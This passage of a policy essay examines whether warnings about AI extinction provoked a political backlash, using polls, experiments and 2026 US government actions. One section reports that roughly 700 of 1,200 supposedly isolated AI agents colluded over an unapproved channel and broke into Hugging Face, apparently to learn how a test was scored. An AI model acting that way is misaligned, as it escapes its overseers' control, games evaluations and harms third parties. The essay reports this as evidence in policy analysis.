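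Changes in trust make that more likely. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found, the figures were 61 per cent for Republicans and 74 per cent for Democrats. The parties had distrusted AI companies about equally in 2024, but by 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans doubted that the companies would develop AI responsibly.

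Voters in both parties had heard the same warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that on polarised issues people tend to adopt the views of their own party's politicians. If that happened here, the politicians changed their position first and some of their voters followed.

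One study hints that alarm can make the subject more partisan. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of survey answers about European rules, compared people who saw AI mainly as a risk with people who saw it mainly as an opportunity. It describes the first group's attitudes to regulation as more "politically activated". A warning that persuades people might therefore also divide them. But the study only found a correlation, and people who already think politically may be quicker to see risks.

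Americans in both parties continued to support regulation after Paris. Tech Brew (2025) lists three sets of polling, including a YouGov poll for UMass Amherst, which found that people across party lines feared AI and wanted it regulated. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across party lines said the government had not done enough to regulate AI, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. But almost all of this polling is American, so it doesn't show whether the French public had tired of the warnings by the time Macron's government planned its summit.

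### Why politicians could ignore a majority

A person can tell a pollster they favour AI regulation and never think about it when voting. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue, relative to others, its salience. Public support for regulation puts little pressure on politicians when the issue has low salience.

Soon after the Paris summit, Leicht accepted that safety rules poll well, but wrote that when people rank the issues they care about, AI safety is "nowhere to be seen". He called it "no vote winner yet". Its opponents could appeal to things voters did care about by presenting deregulation as an attack on bureaucracy and the race with China as a defence of American supremacy.

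Survey evidence supports him. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation polled about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Two of the people who wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* work at the foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at internet searches. Very few people searched for "AI extinction", even around the time of the two letters and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

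Vance could therefore turn against AI safety even if the public hadn't, as long as few people minded. This also suggests a weaker version of the backlash claim, which I find more plausible than the original: advocates didn't lose public support by talking about extinction, but they missed a chance to gain more. If they had spent 2023 talking about jobs and children, more voters might have cared about AI safety by 2025, and governments might have found it harder to change course.

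### Experiments with messages about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues tested part of this idea on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups.

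This result suggests that talking about extinction is a poor way to start a mass movement, but it is weak evidence of a backlash. One of six ranked themes must come last, even if people find all six persuasive. The study had no control group that saw no message, and it didn't measure whether a message about extinction made anyone less willing to support regulation. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could greatly lower the theme's result. One message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme.

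Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which complicates the usual advice to avoid talk of catastrophe. Republican politicians had the most reason to listen to these voters, and Biden's order and the Seoul declaration had both covered the danger of such weapons.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a control group to test a different complaint, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument. If it were true, the warnings might have lost AI policy some of its natural supporters.

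Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Two included only Americans, and half the participants in the third were British. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news items about existential risks, five about immediate harms or five about benefits, while a control group read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

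Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The reading did not reliably make them less concerned about present harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. In the third, which had more American participants, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

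These results count against the idea that people recoil from the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues had suggested that they would, because reminders of death make people defensive, but the views of Hoes and Gilardi's participants moved slightly towards the warnings. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiments don't show what two years of headlines would do. The second experiment also measured support for AI policy, the outcome that matters most for the backlash claim, but the main article reports only how people rated the risks and benefits.

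A much smaller study tested a far stronger message. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for the claim in its title. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the discussion. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and probably included few people who found the book's title ridiculous.

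### An experiment with radical and moderate groups

Another part of the backlash claim is that moderate proposals suffered because people associated them with extreme ones. This is called the negative radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested for it in two experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 Americans.

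Participants first read about one campaign group. The researchers independently varied whether the group's aims were radical (in the climate experiment, ending all fossil fuel use within a year) and whether its tactics were radical (damaging property and throwing stones at employees' cars). Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

Radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal-rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a hundred-point scale in the climate experiment. Both effects were small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants seem to have found the moderates more reasonable by comparison. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates, although they greatly reduced support for the group that held them. The results did not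 depend on whether participants were Republicans or Democrats.

The people who warned about AI in 2023 mostly had radical aims but conventional tactics. They wrote letters, and even Yudkowsky's article about airstrikes was about what governments should be willing to do. If the experiment's findings apply here, the call for a pause should have made its supporters less popular but barely changed support for a modest proposal for model testing. That fits neither the negative effect in the backlash claim nor the positive effect that may have helped Sunak.

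Simpson and colleagues warn that their design favours a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. They also think that opponents who persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same could weaken or reverse the effect. No opponent did that in the experiment, but Cruz did something close to it in 2024, when he mocked bias rules and fears of annihilation in the same speech.

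### The missing evidence about officials

Ordinary people answered nearly all of these survey questions, but the political turn came from officials, donors and advisers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises this problem with Hoes and Gilardi's result, which may show that individuals are not distracted but does not show how the same stories affect funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. Andreessen's reaction to a White House meeting probably mattered more than a quarter-point shift among thousands of survey participants.

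The best available survey of officials, by Hatz and colleagues, covers only local ones. About 500 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities responded in spring 2022, and about 500 in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 per cent, a bigger increase than among Democrats. So local Republican politicians, at least, did not initially respond to that spring's events by turning against regulation. But ChatGPT could explain the increase as well as the letters could, and 57 per cent of the officials thought they were unlikely to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, so they could favour regulation without having to face the companies that opposed it.

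A better test would be an experiment on legislators or their staff. Researchers could show them a modest proposal, such as a duty to report safety tests, and randomly vary whether the reason given is human extinction, biological weapons or no particular danger. They should also vary how much the proposal demands and who is asking for it, since Vance objected mainly to costly rules and to the companies asking for them. Some participants should also see an opponent's reply that links the proposal to calls to halt AI development.

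The researchers would need to ask officials whether they agree with the proposal and also whether they would co-sponsor a bill, give it staff time or meet the group behind it, then repeat the questions some months later. They would also have to separate private belief from public position, because a politician can find AI frightening and still campaign against rules for it. For donors, the researchers would need to measure whether a proposal makes donors spend money to defeat it.

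Such an experiment would be difficult to run. Researchers would need about 800 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. Congress has only 535 voting members, so they would have to rely on staff or state legislators. It is also too late to reproduce the conditions of 2023. Leicht recalls that politicians at the time knew how little they understood about AI and were glad to have an expert explain it. By 2025 many had firm opinions, and their aides could look up which side the expert had taken on SB 1047.

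## Whether renewed warnings in 2026 provoked the same reaction

2026 offered something like a second test of whether warnings of AI catastrophe provoke a political reaction against "AI safety". The warnings of 2023 returned, louder and with more specific demands, while Trump was still president and Vance still vice president, so a change of government can't explain what American officials did next. The test is imperfect because AI had also become far more capable, but the competing explanations still predict different outcomes.

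| Explanation | Prediction if the warnings return | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Backlash** | Officials turn on the people giving the warnings and resist even modest safety measures | Officials adopt safety measures while the warnings are loud |
| **Change of government** | Little changes, because the same party holds the White House | The administration changes course without an election |
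| **Economic interest** | Officials support whatever helps the industry grow | Officials impose limits that cost American companies money |
| **Rivalry with China** | Officials refuse limits while China seems close behind, and soften if China offers restraint | Chinese offers make no difference |
| **A shallow turn** | Testing continues under the name of security, whatever officials say in public | Testing stops |

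Hostility from Trump's officials would fit several of these explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Changes of mind are better evidence, and the first came in the spring.

### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic had given about fifty companies early access to Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to exploit software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies, while the National Security Agency used the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. By early May the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American safety institute, early access to their models.

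This was a sudden change. A month earlier, Trump's officials had pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon state bills on AI safety and transparency. The administration was also in court defending its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the quarrel over military contracts. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models while others tried to give more agencies access to Mythos. Platformer, whose columnist is engaged to an Anthropic employee, treated the episode as vindicating people who had worried about safety. The episode at least shows that officials who had mocked such worries would act on a danger they could see for themselves.

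Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May, and the White House had invited AI executives to the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". This is about as clear a case of a negative radical flank effect as the dispute offers, because Sacks associated the draft with people who feared extinction even though it was voluntary and concerned hacking.

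The effect lasted twelve days. On 2 June Trump signed nearly the same text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to do two main things about frontier models within sixty days:

- develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, with the director of the NSA deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models"
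- design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help to choose

The May draft had allowed ninety days, and some in the industry had wanted fourteen. Trump also said that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. He again attacked the "bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration in the opening lines.

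Trump's order was narrower and weaker than Biden's 2023 order. It left out biological weapons and models that evade human control, and it does not contain the word "safety". But it went further than Biden's request for reports of companies' tests by inviting companies to hand over the model itself.

The shorter period didn't reassure opponents of regulation. Sean Cooksey, who had been Vance's counsel before joining the lobbying firm BGR, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over delay but "lost the war". He noted that the industry still feared a voluntary system would become compulsory. Adam Thierer, the free-market analyst who had praised Vance's Paris speech, told Lennett's readers much the same, writing of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, thought the order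 did almost nothing. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a drastic shift, which is fair about the direction of the change but overstates its size.

The administration acted once people presented the danger as a cybersecurity problem and gave evidence for it, after years of extinction warnings had failed to persuade it. This could be read as some support for the backlash claim, but officials had also never had a model like Mythos in front of them before. Because the framing and the evidence changed together, we can't tell from the order which of them mattered.

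### A voluntary scheme with little choice

Amodei called for more in an essay published about a week after Trump signed. He wanted compulsory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Andreessen and Vance had made the same complaints since 2023.

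The administration soon became much stricter in practice than its order. The Chinese business news service Yicai described the events in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. In mid-June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access one customer at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said a company could not really refuse once the White House decided its model was a security risk.

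These restrictions cost American companies money, which is evidence against the idea that the administration simply did whatever helped the industry grow. They are harder to use as evidence about AI safety, because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts. Five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House questioning the basis for the directive, and said they wanted public rules made with Congress instead of instructions that kept changing.

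*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had finished its testing framework by its August deadline but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. At a closed meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that the tests would not yet cover open models, the kind that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were defending. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This fits the shallow view fairly well, since the government was testing models under the name of security while saying little about it. But outsiders cannot tell how good the tests are or whether they cover anything beyond hacking.

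### The break-in and the warnings of September

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, later found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. People who warned about loss of control in 2023 had to rely on arguments about future systems, but after the break-in they could point to a real attack that no human had ordered.

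Later in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

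More senior people had said similar things with much less effect. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier resignations or collective statements since 2023. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Colleagues also backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's alignment teams, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

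In another essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He described the Hugging Face agents as a fanatically devoted collective and worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet. He promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and urged other companies to do the same and to agree on common safety standards. Altman agreed that the companies needed to "pace the frontier" and said he would accept similar oversight. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," though four months earlier he had lobbied against a voluntary thirteen-week review of new models.

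This coalition was stranger than the one behind the letters of 2023. Altman and Amodei had signed the extinction statement that year but not the call for a pause. Now the heads of the leading companies were asking for a slower pace, which had been the radicals' position in 2023.

### The reaction in Washington

Trump responded the next day by blaming "very negative forces" for raising fears of "things that won't happen". He said that "whoever wins AI wins", but added that "we could put guardrails". A day later he was angrier. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* reports that he also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". In a post quoted by Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect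 little angel".

Trump's reaction in September 2026 is better evidence for the backlash claim than anything he said when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In 2025 he complained about ideology and burdens on companies, but in 2026 he attacked the warnings themselves as false within days of hearing them. He also singled out a man whose company, Anthropic, he had been fighting for months, so some of his anger may have been about the company.

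Vance was calmer when he spoke to reporters on 14 September. He found it "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a Trojan horse". He had made the same argument in Paris, and before that in the Senate, and reporters had asked him about the subject, so it is doubtful that the new warnings provoked his remarks. He also said more in favour of rules than he had in Paris. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) records him saying that the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on a system so that it would last.

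Senator Ted Cruz, who had mocked such fears in 2023, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's post. If warnings of extinction reliably turned politicians like him against the subject, he should have been more scornful the second time. But his alarm doesn't mean he would support a law. Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, while Sunil reports that other lawmakers argued too much regulation would hold back innovation and growth.

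### Xi at the White House

Foreign governments mostly moved in the opposite direction from Trump. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing models that nobody could control. World leaders asked for stronger safeguards at the United Nations General Assembly later in September, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought the administration and its allies were isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules.

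Xi Jinping, China's leader, visited the White House on 24 September and urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted any curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). China did not oppose international oversight, as long as it took place within the United Nations (The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026)).

If Trump refused limits mainly because he feared the US would be restraining itself alone, Xi's statement should at least have interested him. It made no visible difference, which counts somewhat against the China explanation, at least the version in which that fear was sincere. A speech is easy to make, though, and an American official could reasonably want a way to check Chinese compliance before slowing down. But Trump did not publicly ask for one. He talked about staying ahead, which fits a government that thinks it is winning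 a prisoner's dilemma better than one looking for a way out of a trust dilemma.

### A pledge, a task force and three proposals

About two weeks after calling the concerns a hoax, Trump met AI executives and announced a safety agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, promising internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no means of enforcement. Trump still opposed legislation. Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May draft, called the agreement "a start".

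The agreement resembles the commitments companies made at Seoul in 2024, and like them it is voluntary. It also covers alignment, which Trump had left out of his June order. He had therefore accepted slightly more of the safety agenda after the loudest warnings of extinction than before them. Perhaps he hoped to avoid something stricter. Even so, this counts against the view that such warnings mainly make governments do less.

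On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The name uses a term common among the people he had just accused of a hoax. But an intelligence chief will probably think first about foreign rivals and spies, so the task force could just as easily help the US race China on AI as slow that race down.

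Trump's statements in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The two remarks are compatible if he meant guardrails that he controls and can remove. Since June he had built roughly this kind, with a secret test, a voluntary pledge and a task force inside the executive branch.

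Members of Congress wanted something more durable. At the end of September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that advances in the technology had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. By 4 December, members had made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

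| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

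None of these proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take eighteen months to start. But they go well beyond what Congress considered in 2024, when the bill from Romney and his colleagues attracted five senators. Schiff's proposal amounts to the licensing that Clark thought would create an army of opponents. The SAFE AI Act would give the government a version of the power to slow development that signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted it to use. Critics had said for three years that these demands had discredited the cause, but legislators were now including them in bills.

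Republican support remained low. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, while the Romney bill had two. The partisan explanation still describes Congress reasonably well, but it can't explain the administration's change of course in the spring.

### Too many causes at once

Hostility and support both grew after the September warnings, but it is unclear how much the warnings caused either, because AI had also changed. A senator who took the subject seriously in September 2026 might have been reacting to Coxon, to Mythos, or to hundreds of AI agents attacking a company. The warnings were also partly a response to the July break-in, which Amodei used as his main example, so the order of events can't separate the effects of the warnings from those of the break-in.

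Three episodes in 2026 suggest that demonstrated danger did more than warnings to move the government, and that warnings by themselves mostly produced indifference. In February, before Mythos and the break-in, Sharma warned that "the world is in peril", and politicians barely reacted. In the spring, Mythos alarmed officials without any mass campaign about extinction, and they moved towards review. In September, the warnings followed both a frightening model and a frightening incident, and the response was large and divided. Three episodes are weak evidence, though, and they differed in other ways. The administration's critics in September wanted the whole industry to slow down, while in May the government was considering only an early look at new models.

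Lichtenberg offers another explanation for the size of the response, which is that Coxon's warning reached people who were already angry with the industry. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. By February and March 2026, opinion had turned against building them, largely over electricity bills, and over the summer the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania moved to pause or restrict them. Lichtenberg also suggests that the warning may have spread partly through an availability cascade, in which a belief, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. If either account is right, part of the support in Congress may come from the industry's unpopularity and have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

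The 2026 warnings were not an independent second test, either. In May 2026 Sacks described his opponents with a word he had been using since 2025, and Vance had been making his argument about incumbents since 2024. The events of 2026 don't show whether the 2023 warnings helped to create those habits, which would make some of the later hostility a delayed effect of them, or whether the two men would have opposed regulation anyway.

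Trump's administration restricted models in June, and it obtained promises about alignment in the same month that he denounced the warnings. These actions rule out a strong version of the backlash claim, in which talk of extinction makes it impossible for a government like his to act on safety. A weaker version is still possible, in which the June order might have come sooner, allowed the government more than thirty days, or covered more than hacking if safety had not been associated with "doomers". Sacks's success in delaying the order is some evidence for this version.

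### The Geneva summit

The next summit in the series is set for 21 and 22 June 2027 in Geneva. Trump will still be in office, as he was for Paris and Delhi, so an election could not explain a different American response. If the Swiss hosts put catastrophic risk back into the text, the response would also be easier to interpret than the refusal in Paris, because nobody has yet asked this administration to accept or reject a summit declaration that says people might lose control of AI.
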